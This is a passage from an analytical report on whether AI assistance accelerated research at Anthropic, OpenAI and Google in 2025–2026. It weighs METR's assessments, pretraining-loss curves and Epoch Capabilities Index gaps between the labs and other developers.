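Even a lasting change of slope may have nothing to do with AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous writer's LessWrong thread that has run since 2024, points out that Anthropic's acceleration resembles an earlier one at OpenAI. Epoch AI dates the public frontier's earlier acceleration, which came with reasoning models, to April 2024. nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration was OpenAI's, and that nothing similar happened at Anthropic until late 2025. Each lab would then have sped up once, by about a factor of two. Nobody credits OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which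 were too weak in 2024, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's couldn't also have come from large-scale reasoning training, which arrived there later.

This objection is serious. If it is right, Anthropic's new pace could last for years without any feedback from AI, as OpenAI's did after 2024. One difficulty for the objection is that Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its scores began to climb faster. However, Anthropic may not have used this kind of training on a large scale until the autumn.

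### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR partly agrees with the sceptics about 2025. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have improved at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI would then have sped up research by a factor of 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.67.

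METR is more confident about what didn't cause the acceleration than about what did. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. That finding doesn't settle nostalgebraist's objection, because a lab that learns a better way to train can get more from the same growth in compute.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that before AI, testing an idea could take a day or two of coding, so people skipped some experiments, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life."

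Readers have to take the 80% largely on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories removed as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also disclosed that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, and that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

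Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, argued publicly that the details could show other labs how to go faster. If they are right, Anthropic knew useful things in October 2026 that its rivals did not, which is one of the conditions for a growing time lag. But companies call many things confidential, and outsiders can't judge how useful the redacted details were.

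### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the policy's July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

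In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

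METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR had similarly accepted the February report's conclusion about risk but criticized the argument for it.

Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In early November, the company stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

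The announcement is weaker evidence of a doubling than it sounds, because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The policy's baseline also differs from METR's. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that that period may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had once sustained a faster rate without much help from AI, doubling the slower rate wouldn't meet the policy's threshold.

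Most forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, estimated at least 1.5 times.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, its researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. Cotra, who didn't take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, works out how much more.

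Her argument starts from "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Anthropic has called those gains compute multipliers. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to supply all of the acceleration. The required increase in their growth rate is

m = 1 + (G − 1) / s

Here G is how many times faster overall progress has become, and s is the share of the old progress that came from better algorithms. *AI 2027* put that share at about half, and Greenblatt puts it at two thirds. With G equal to 2, the multipliers have to grow 3 times as fast under the first estimate and 2.5 times as fast under the second. Cotra also gets 2.5–3, then widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

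Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so in her Cobb-Douglas function algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making that progress 2 to 3 times as fast with the same chips therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, she accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that moves faster also uses up its easy improvements faster, while its staff grows at about the old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, Anthropic needs an uplift of about 10, which she describes as each researcher living through ten days for every day outside.

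The uplift of 12 that Anthropic staff reported adds little support because it came from informal emoji polls on Slack. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. With Greenblatt's weight of 55%, doubling overall progress requires an uplift of 5.3, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. With a weight of one third, it requires between 16 and 27. The starting figure matters just as much. Using the lower of METR's estimates, that Anthropic's progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, Cotra's method gives an initial uplift of only 2.6 to 3.2. This is much closer to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from the company's code output, although Kwa's figure was for the spring and covered only help with coding.

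Cotra's model also gives an estimate of how much an advantage in AI assistance would widen the gap between labs. Suppose Anthropic's staff get an uplift of 10, a rival's staff get 5, and half of progress comes from algorithms. If both labs started at 14 points a year, Anthropic would speed up to about 29 and the rival to about 23. The rival would fall behind by around 6 points a year despite its own large speedup. If uplifts have become this large, a difference between two labs' assistants should soon be visible in the labs' scores.

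### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence measures an earlier stage of a model's development. Pretraining loss is how badly a base model, which has finished pretraining but not post-training, predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in the text, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

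loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

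overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main numbers. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 37%, using a geometric average. At 0.91 the probability is 40%, and at 0.76 it is 47%.

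*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's loss figures. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate. METR excluded an unreleased model with an even lower loss from the fit.

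The factor of seven is uncertain. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR's estimates range from about four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend.

### What loss leaves out

A sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining or what it gains by thinking longer before answering. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Reasoning models transformed what AI could do during those years, and nearly all of that progress was invisible in the loss.

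OpenAI's pretraining loss fell suddenly in 2026, but according to Techkoll, METR found no matching bend in benchmark performance, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index of its own. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers suggested in a research note of December 5 that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Benchmark scores depend on this skill as well as on the base model, and the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models.

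The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, after GPT-4. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and the chart would miss some of the progress between GPT-4 and its successors. That would make the early trend too flat, but the new tokenizer couldn't have produced the fall in 2026.

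### Two years of stalled pretraining

The simplest rival explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, as people who follow the company widely believe, and that it then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when METR's line bends.

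On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary human research in a few months and used computing power it had not yet been able to use. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually expect to take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account but considers it the leading explanation.

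The dates support gw's view. Most OpenAI engineers had switched to coding agents only by December 2025. A model that appeared in February or March 2026 came from research and training that had started well before then, so agents can have contributed little to the bend itself. They may have helped more with the models that followed. A fall caused by catching up should slow once the backlog of ideas runs out, while one caused by better AI assistance should continue or speed up. By December 2026, OpenAI had less than a year of data after the bend, which is too little to tell which is happening.

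### Comparing the two labs

OpenAI's publication prompted Anthropic to release its own loss curve on December 4. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, he also said that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's scores on measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index but hardly changed its loss.

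According to Techkoll's summary, METR interprets the new curve as showing that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling steadily, which would make a change in its slope less pronounced.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | AECI, which covers the finished model | Pretraining loss, which covers only the base model |
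| When the pace changed | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| Pace compared with before | 1.9 times | 7.1 times |
| Range across analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | About 4 to 10 |
| Main rival explanation | Large-scale reasoning training arrived late | Pretraining had stalled for two years |

The two numbers can't be compared, because a point on an index and a hundredth of a unit of loss have no common scale. The two loss curves can't show which lab is ahead either, because the labs tested their models on different text, and some text is much easier to predict. Labs also split text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. A fair comparison would require both labs to test their base models on the same text, which neither had trained on, and measure loss per character.

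The data are still some evidence against one version of lead amplification, in which a single lab speeds up while its rivals do not. Both labs sped up on the measures they published. But the same would be true if both had good AI assistants and Anthropic's were better, so the data don't rule out a slowly growing lead.

If nostalgebraist and gw are both right, the result was close to the opposite of amplification, because each lab sped up by fixing its own weakness in an area where the other had been doing better. OpenAI had been early with reasoning models but neglected pretraining, while Anthropic had kept improving its pretraining but was late with large-scale reasoning training. Fixing these weaknesses would tend to make the labs more alike, whether they copied each other or reached the same methods independently. This account is weakest for the later part of 2026, when METR, which had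 seen non-public evidence, believed that AI was causing most of Anthropic's acceleration.

Google DeepMind has published nothing comparable to either record. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on Google and other labs to release their loss figures, because the trend within one lab is informative even if outsiders can't at first compare figures across companies. METR's estimate of 1.4 includes other developers' models but doesn't measure how fast any of those developers is improving. Google may have sped up as much as its two rivals or hardly at all, and for now the only way to tell is from the scores of its released Gemini models.

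## Benchmark gaps among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its engineers had just switched to coding agents. Anthropic overtook it in June 2026, and the two were level in October. Google fell well behind both in the first half of the year, then recovered most of the lost ground. If AI-assisted research enlarges a lead, OpenAI should have pulled away from Anthropic and Google during 2026.

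### Each lab's best score since mid-2024

The table gives the best score among the models each lab had released by each date. The scores come from Epoch AI's index as of September 1, 2026.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2024 | 128.8 | 130.0 | 127.2 |
| December 31, 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 135.2 |
| June 30, 2025 | 147.5 | 143.0 | 145.8 |
| December 31, 2025 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 153.1 |
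| June 30, 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 154.6 |
| August 13, 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 157.1 |

Google's position in mid-2026 is an example of how these scores are converted into gaps and lags. Its best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 154.61, which was 7.9 points below the highest score, 162.48, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The first rival model to beat 154.61 was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, with 155.07, on December 11, 2025. That was 201 days before June 30, so Google's lag was 6.6 months. Measuring from the first rival to pass the score, whichever lab it was, keeps the lag from jumping when a different lab takes the lead.

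| Date | Leader | How far the others trailed |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI 1.2 points, 0.3 months; Google 2.8 points, 2.7 months |
| December 31, 2024 | OpenAI | Google 7.5 points, 3.6 months; Anthropic 8.4 points, 3.6 months |
| June 30, 2025 | OpenAI | Google 1.7 points, 2.5 months; Anthropic 4.5 points, 3.0 months |
| December 31, 2025 | OpenAI | Google 2.0 points, 0.7 months; Anthropic 5.1 points, 4.8 months |
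| June 30, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI 0.8 points, 0.7 months; Google 7.9 points, 6.6 months |
| August 13, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI 0.8 points, 2.1 months; Google 5.4 points, 5.3 months |

Small errors in a score can change a lag by months. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a score of 149.97, just below the 150.00 that GPT-5 had scored in August. If Opus 4.5 had scored a tenth of a point higher, the first rival model above it would have been GPT-5 Pro, from October, and Anthropic's lag would have been 2.8 months instead of 4.8. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored half a point higher, Google's mid-2026 lag would have been 4.8 months instead of 6.6.

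Part of OpenAI's lead also comes from its Pro models, which use more computing power on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, compared with 158.7 for GPT-5.5. Without the Pro versions, OpenAI would have led Google by only a quarter of a point at the end of 2025, and Anthropic by 3.3 points instead of 5.1.

From mid-2024 to mid-August 2026, the three labs improved by similar amounts. OpenAI gained 33 points, Anthropic 32 and Google 30. The gaps between them widened and narrowed during that time.

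### The gap that reasoning models opened

The biggest lead any of the three labs held over both its rivals in this period came in late 2024, when coding agents barely existed. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. o1-mini scored 136.6, which was 7.6 points above OpenAI's previous best and 6.6 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader until then. The full o1 model, released in December, scored 142.7.

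That put Google 7.5 points behind OpenAI and Anthropic 8.4 points behind. At 14 points a year, each gap equals more than half a year of progress. But both labs lagged by only 3.6 months, because OpenAI had gained most of those points in two jumps.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic and Google lasted just over three months. The Chinese lab DeepSeek came within three points of o1 in January 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reasoning mode, came within a point in February, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 by two points on March 31. OpenAI retook first place 16 days later with o3, but by only 2.4 points.

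AI assistance can't explain much of this, since even the tools of early 2025 slowed the developers in METR's trial. A better explanation is that OpenAI found a new way to train models and its rivals soon worked it out, even though OpenAI hid its models' full reasoning text.

The episode gives a sense of how large a gap can get without coding agents. Google's 7.9-point gap in June 2026 was large, but smaller than Anthropic's 18 months earlier, and Anthropic later took the lead.

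### Tests for a faster pace

Feedback from AI-assisted research should also show up in the progress of the frontier as a whole. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

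On the three measures that showed acceleration, two straight lines fitted the scores best overall, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. Scores jumped once when reasoning models arrived, then rose two to three times as fast as before. A new training method could easily produce this pattern, whereas feedback from AI-assisted research would be more likely to make scores keep accelerating. Some accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so the April analysis couldn't rule out continuing acceleration.

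Epoch AI also warned that the three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so labs can train their models heavily. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs haven't trained much for such conditions, which may be why WeirdML showed no acceleration.

The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* reached a similar conclusion from METR's data in early 2026. Time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, but for models released in 2024 and 2025 they doubled about every three and a half months. The author attributed much of the speedup to labs rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, and expected the old pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once that training used a large share of the labs' computing power.

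By the summer of 2026, the Epoch index showed neither a slowdown nor a second acceleration. A straight line still fitted the record-setting models since September 2024, and the newest of them, Fable 5, scored half a point above it. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5, while the best public score was still 162.5, which was within the line's prediction interval of 161.2 to 169.9.

This can be reconciled with METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. Anthropic was behind when it sped up, so it had to catch up before it could raise the frontier. It reached the top in June 2026, so any effect on the frontier would have appeared only after that.

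The public scores also allow a rough check of METR's estimate. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gained 20.4 points, or 12.9 a year. From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 in June 2026, it gained 15.6 points, or 22.4 a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. This falls between the 1.4 and 1.9 that METR found with Anthropic's internal index. However, if the comparison stops at Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the rate is 16.4 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier rate. A large part of the acceleration in Anthropic's public scores therefore depends on Fable 5.

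### The first half of 2026

Coding agents could hardly have affected published scores before the spring of 2026, so the gaps from then on matter most as evidence of lead amplification. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic changed too quickly to show a trend. Both companies released models on February 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.2 points. On April 23, GPT-5.5 Pro increased OpenAI's lead to 5.8 points. Less than seven weeks later, Fable 5 put Anthropic 0.8 points ahead. Judged by the April scores alone, OpenAI would have appeared to be pulling away just when agents should have begun to help.

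That last difference is too small to be meaningful, since the 90% intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap almost completely. But OpenAI's 5.1-point lead at the end of 2025 had certainly disappeared. If better AI assistance was helping OpenAI extend its lead, other factors more than offset that effect.

Anthropic's lag fluctuates less when measured only on days when it released a new best model. It was 5.5 months behind with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, 3.6 months with Opus 4.5 in November and 1.8 months with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The lag grew to 2.3 and then 2.8 months with the next two models before Anthropic took the lead in June. This pattern is consistent with labs speeding up together or a follower learning from the leader, though Anthropic may instead have had more room to improve its methods.

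Google's widening gap with the other two labs looks more like amplification. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic gained 12.5 points and OpenAI 6.6, but Google gained only 1.6. The intervals for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 don't overlap, so the gap in June was real. Good coding agents could have helped Anthropic and OpenAI pull ahead of Google.

However, Google released no new flagship model between February and mid-August, only Gemini models from its Flash line, which is designed to be fast and cheap. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which raised Google's best score to 157.1 in August, was being compared with much larger models. The 7.9-point gap that summer is therefore weaker evidence about Google's research than it seems.

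Google's lag also grew when measured on release days. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 2.3 months behind in February 2026, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was 5.3 months behind in August. The August figure comes from a small model, so Google's next large model would be the best test.

### Google's return and Anthropic's new record

Scores from autumn 2026 can't go into the same table because Epoch AI estimates all its scores together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. When Lee wrote *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra had 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. By October 23, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported new scores in *The Epoch Brief*, Astra had 169 and Fable 5.1 had 166.

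In that October edition, Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which shared first place. Astra's earlier score was also 166, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that Google had caught up.

Even so, Google had recovered strongly. In early September, its best recent model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 157. Google released Argon to partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13. Astra had passed Argon's score by September 9, when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published its results for Astra. Google was therefore a little over a month behind when it released Argon to the public, if Fable 5.1, which tied with Argon, is not counted as ahead. Mantell and Stewart called this Google's closest approach to the frontier since February.

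Google's lag grew to more than six months and then fell to about one, which is difficult to explain if the leaders' advantage keeps compounding. If better agents had made OpenAI and Anthropic steadily faster than Google all year, Argon should have trailed by more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did in February. Their advantage might still be compounding if Google found an unrelated improvement large enough to hide it, as Anthropic and OpenAI may each have done earlier.

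In November, Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the ECI, as Barry (2026) announced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Epoch AI explains that the new method treats each model's capability as a range of values, each with a probability, and that the published score is the average. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. One point is still more than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in June.

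Under the new method, Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. In October, Astra scored only three points higher than Fable 5.1. If the gap is still about that size under the new method, the error in a comparison between two top models is probably one to two points, much smaller than the intervals around their separate scores would imply. An extra lead of a few points should then be detectable.

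On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record under the same method was 169, set by Astra. The five-point lead equals about four months of progress at the old pace, and the score was above the trend for earlier reasoning models. A second acceleration would appear at roughly this point if Anthropic had kept up its faster pace after taking the lead. Bogaart and colleagues mention AI's contribution to research as a possible cause but add that Fable's score is "just one data point".

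OpenAI responded within about a week with GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two new models as the top two on the index, so GPT-6.2 Astra should be above its predecessor's 169. If it is also below 174, the only rival model ahead of it is Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9, and OpenAI was only days behind at release. It could have trailed by four points but only about a week because Anthropic had gained those points in a single release.

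Scores near 100% make comparisons between the top models somewhat less certain. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9% because no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100% in its formula.

On a benchmark that separates models as sharply as the older ARC-AGI does, clipping a 100% score to 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while clipping it to 99% implies only 22. The overall index changes much less because it combines many benchmarks, but Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still affects it.

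### Rankings on other measures

Different tests put the three labs in different orders in the autumn of 2026:

| Measure | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best | Google's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, October 23 | 169 | 169 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, November 17 | About 62 | First place | 60 |
| GDPx, November 26 | 19.3% | 16.4% | 10.9% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) has the ranking most favourable to Google. GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Fable 5.2, but Gemini 4 Carbon was only about two points behind it. Carbon was a point ahead of Opus 5.5 and about three ahead of the original GPT-6 Astra, which had shared the lead on Epoch's index a month earlier. Of the models Artificial Analysis mentions, only Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat Carbon, and both were new in November. On this measure, Google was probably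 about a week behind.

Results on GDPx are less favourable. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, launched this benchmark on November 1. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields where the firm expects the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, finance, software engineering and recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to improve AI). The tasks are very hard, and the best model on launch day, Opus 5.5, scored only 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, Fable 5.2 second and Gemini 4 Carbon fifth. Carbon scored 10.9%, less than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, so Google trailed by at least two months.

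With so few tasks, luck affects these scores. If each task counted equally and a model could only pass or fail it, the standard error on a score of 18% would be about 2.7 points, almost as large as Astra's lead over Fable. Safety filters also stop some of the best models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore made a second ranking without those fields and with partial credit for the hardest legal and finance tasks. OpenAI also came first in that ranking.

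Kan and colleagues still consider Google decisively behind in nearly all the fields they test. But they admit that SemiAnalysis was wrong when, earlier in 2026, it predicted the demise of Gemini. By November, SemiAnalysis said Google's progress had sped up over the previous few months.

In February 2026, METR's time horizon and Epoch's index ranked GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 differently. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 1.2 points higher on the index, so its time horizon should have been about 19% longer, under the rule that five points double the horizon. But METR gave Opus 4.6 the longer horizon, at 719 minutes.

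Anthropic may not have been ahead by this measure. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noted that some METR staff thought noise had inflated the estimate. METR also publishes the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. One commenter pointed out that on the 80% measure, Opus 4.6 lies on the straight line through OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, about where one would have expected OpenAI's next model to be.

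### Mathematics against software

The labs also have different strengths, which a single score does not show. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as its general index. A model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better on software and worse on mathematics than their general scores predicted. The weakness in mathematics seemed to be shrinking. For both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the mathematics score was within a point of the general score.

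OpenAI had the opposite strengths. In Lee's comparison, the first GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by three in software, 164 to 167. OpenAI nevertheless described Astra as state of the art in software engineering. The problem seems to persist in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Kan and colleagues call bad at software engineering even though it leads their benchmark.

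*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) instead divides the data into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. A lab can therefore lead in agentic capabilities while trailing in general capability, or the reverse.

### Which lead should grow

Coding skill may matter more than general capability to the speed of a lab's research, because its agents help by writing code and running experiments. A weakness at competition mathematics might not slow that work much. When Anthropic's internal scores began to climb faster in October 2025, its best public model, Sonnet 4.5, was three points behind GPT-5 and 5.5 months behind on the day of its release. A lead in general capability should have favored OpenAI, but Anthropic may have been the real leader if coding skill matters more.

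Whether Anthropic led in software in the autumn of 2025 depends on how much better Claude was at software than its general score implied. Fable 5.1 scored three points higher in software than in general, and GPT-6 Astra scored two points lower. If Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had differed from their general scores by the same amounts, Anthropic would have led in software by about two points. That's plausible, but these margins come from models released about a year later.

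A two-point coding lead is also rather small to explain Anthropic's later gains. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5, its general score rose about a third faster than OpenAI's. Even on the generous assumption that each point of coding lead made research 10% faster, two points would make it only 20% faster. The rest of the difference would need another explanation, such as Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale reasoning training.

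Research agents need more than coding skill. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. They did best at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments or interpreting the results. According to Mantell and Stewart, Fable 5.1 and the first GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied, despite Anthropic's lead on the software index. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's new models were ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests how well agents carry out scientific research.

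A lab whose agents use fewer tokens per task can also run more of them on the same chips. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models offered most of the best combinations of performance and output tokens, and that Fable 5.2 was the only model from another lab among them. At the prices customers pay, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the first GPT-6 Astra's overall score for about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI's agents could therefore be as useful to its research as Anthropic's agents are to Anthropic's, even if OpenAI's write slightly worse code.

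Labs can lead in several ways, so it is easy to find a lead that matches their progress after the fact. Even if coding skill were unrelated to progress, the best coder of the three labs would be the fastest improver a third of the time. It is a better test to choose coding in advance and check whether the leader then improves fastest. The first GPT-6 Astra counts somewhat against the hypothesis on that test, because OpenAI took the lead in general capability with it in September 2026 from Anthropic, which had the better public coding model at the time and may have had it for about a year.

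## Benchmark gaps between the leaders and other developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly overtook one another, but up to August 2026 they had not pulled away as a group from other developers. Their main competitors are Meta and xAI in the United States and four Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM). Chinese labs were closer to the frontier that summer than at the end of 2025, Meta had recovered from a very long lag, and only xAI had clearly lost ground. The leaders did much better in the autumn, but there is less evidence about how fast their competitors were improving by then.

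### Open-weight and Chinese models

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2023. In May 2026, it repeated the measurement for the year so far and found a gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

This increase is weak evidence that the leaders were extending their lead. The old gap of 7 points is at the edge of the new interval, and one or two release dates can shift a five-month average substantially.

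The four-month figure also depends on a lenient test of whether open-weight models have caught up. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. Epoch counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of bootstrap samples, in which the benchmark results are redrawn at random and the scores recalculated. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag rises to six months. This is closer to the lag implied by the 8-point gap, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

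In a separate series, Epoch AI compares the best Chinese and American models. From 2023 to December 2025, the Chinese model trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. No Chinese model beat OpenAI's o3 until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did in January 2026, nine months after o3 came out.

The two lags differ even though nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests, because in the country series two models count as equal only if their scores are within a point. Meta also shortened the open-weight lag with Llama 3.1, which was only about a month behind the frontier in July 2024.

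### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

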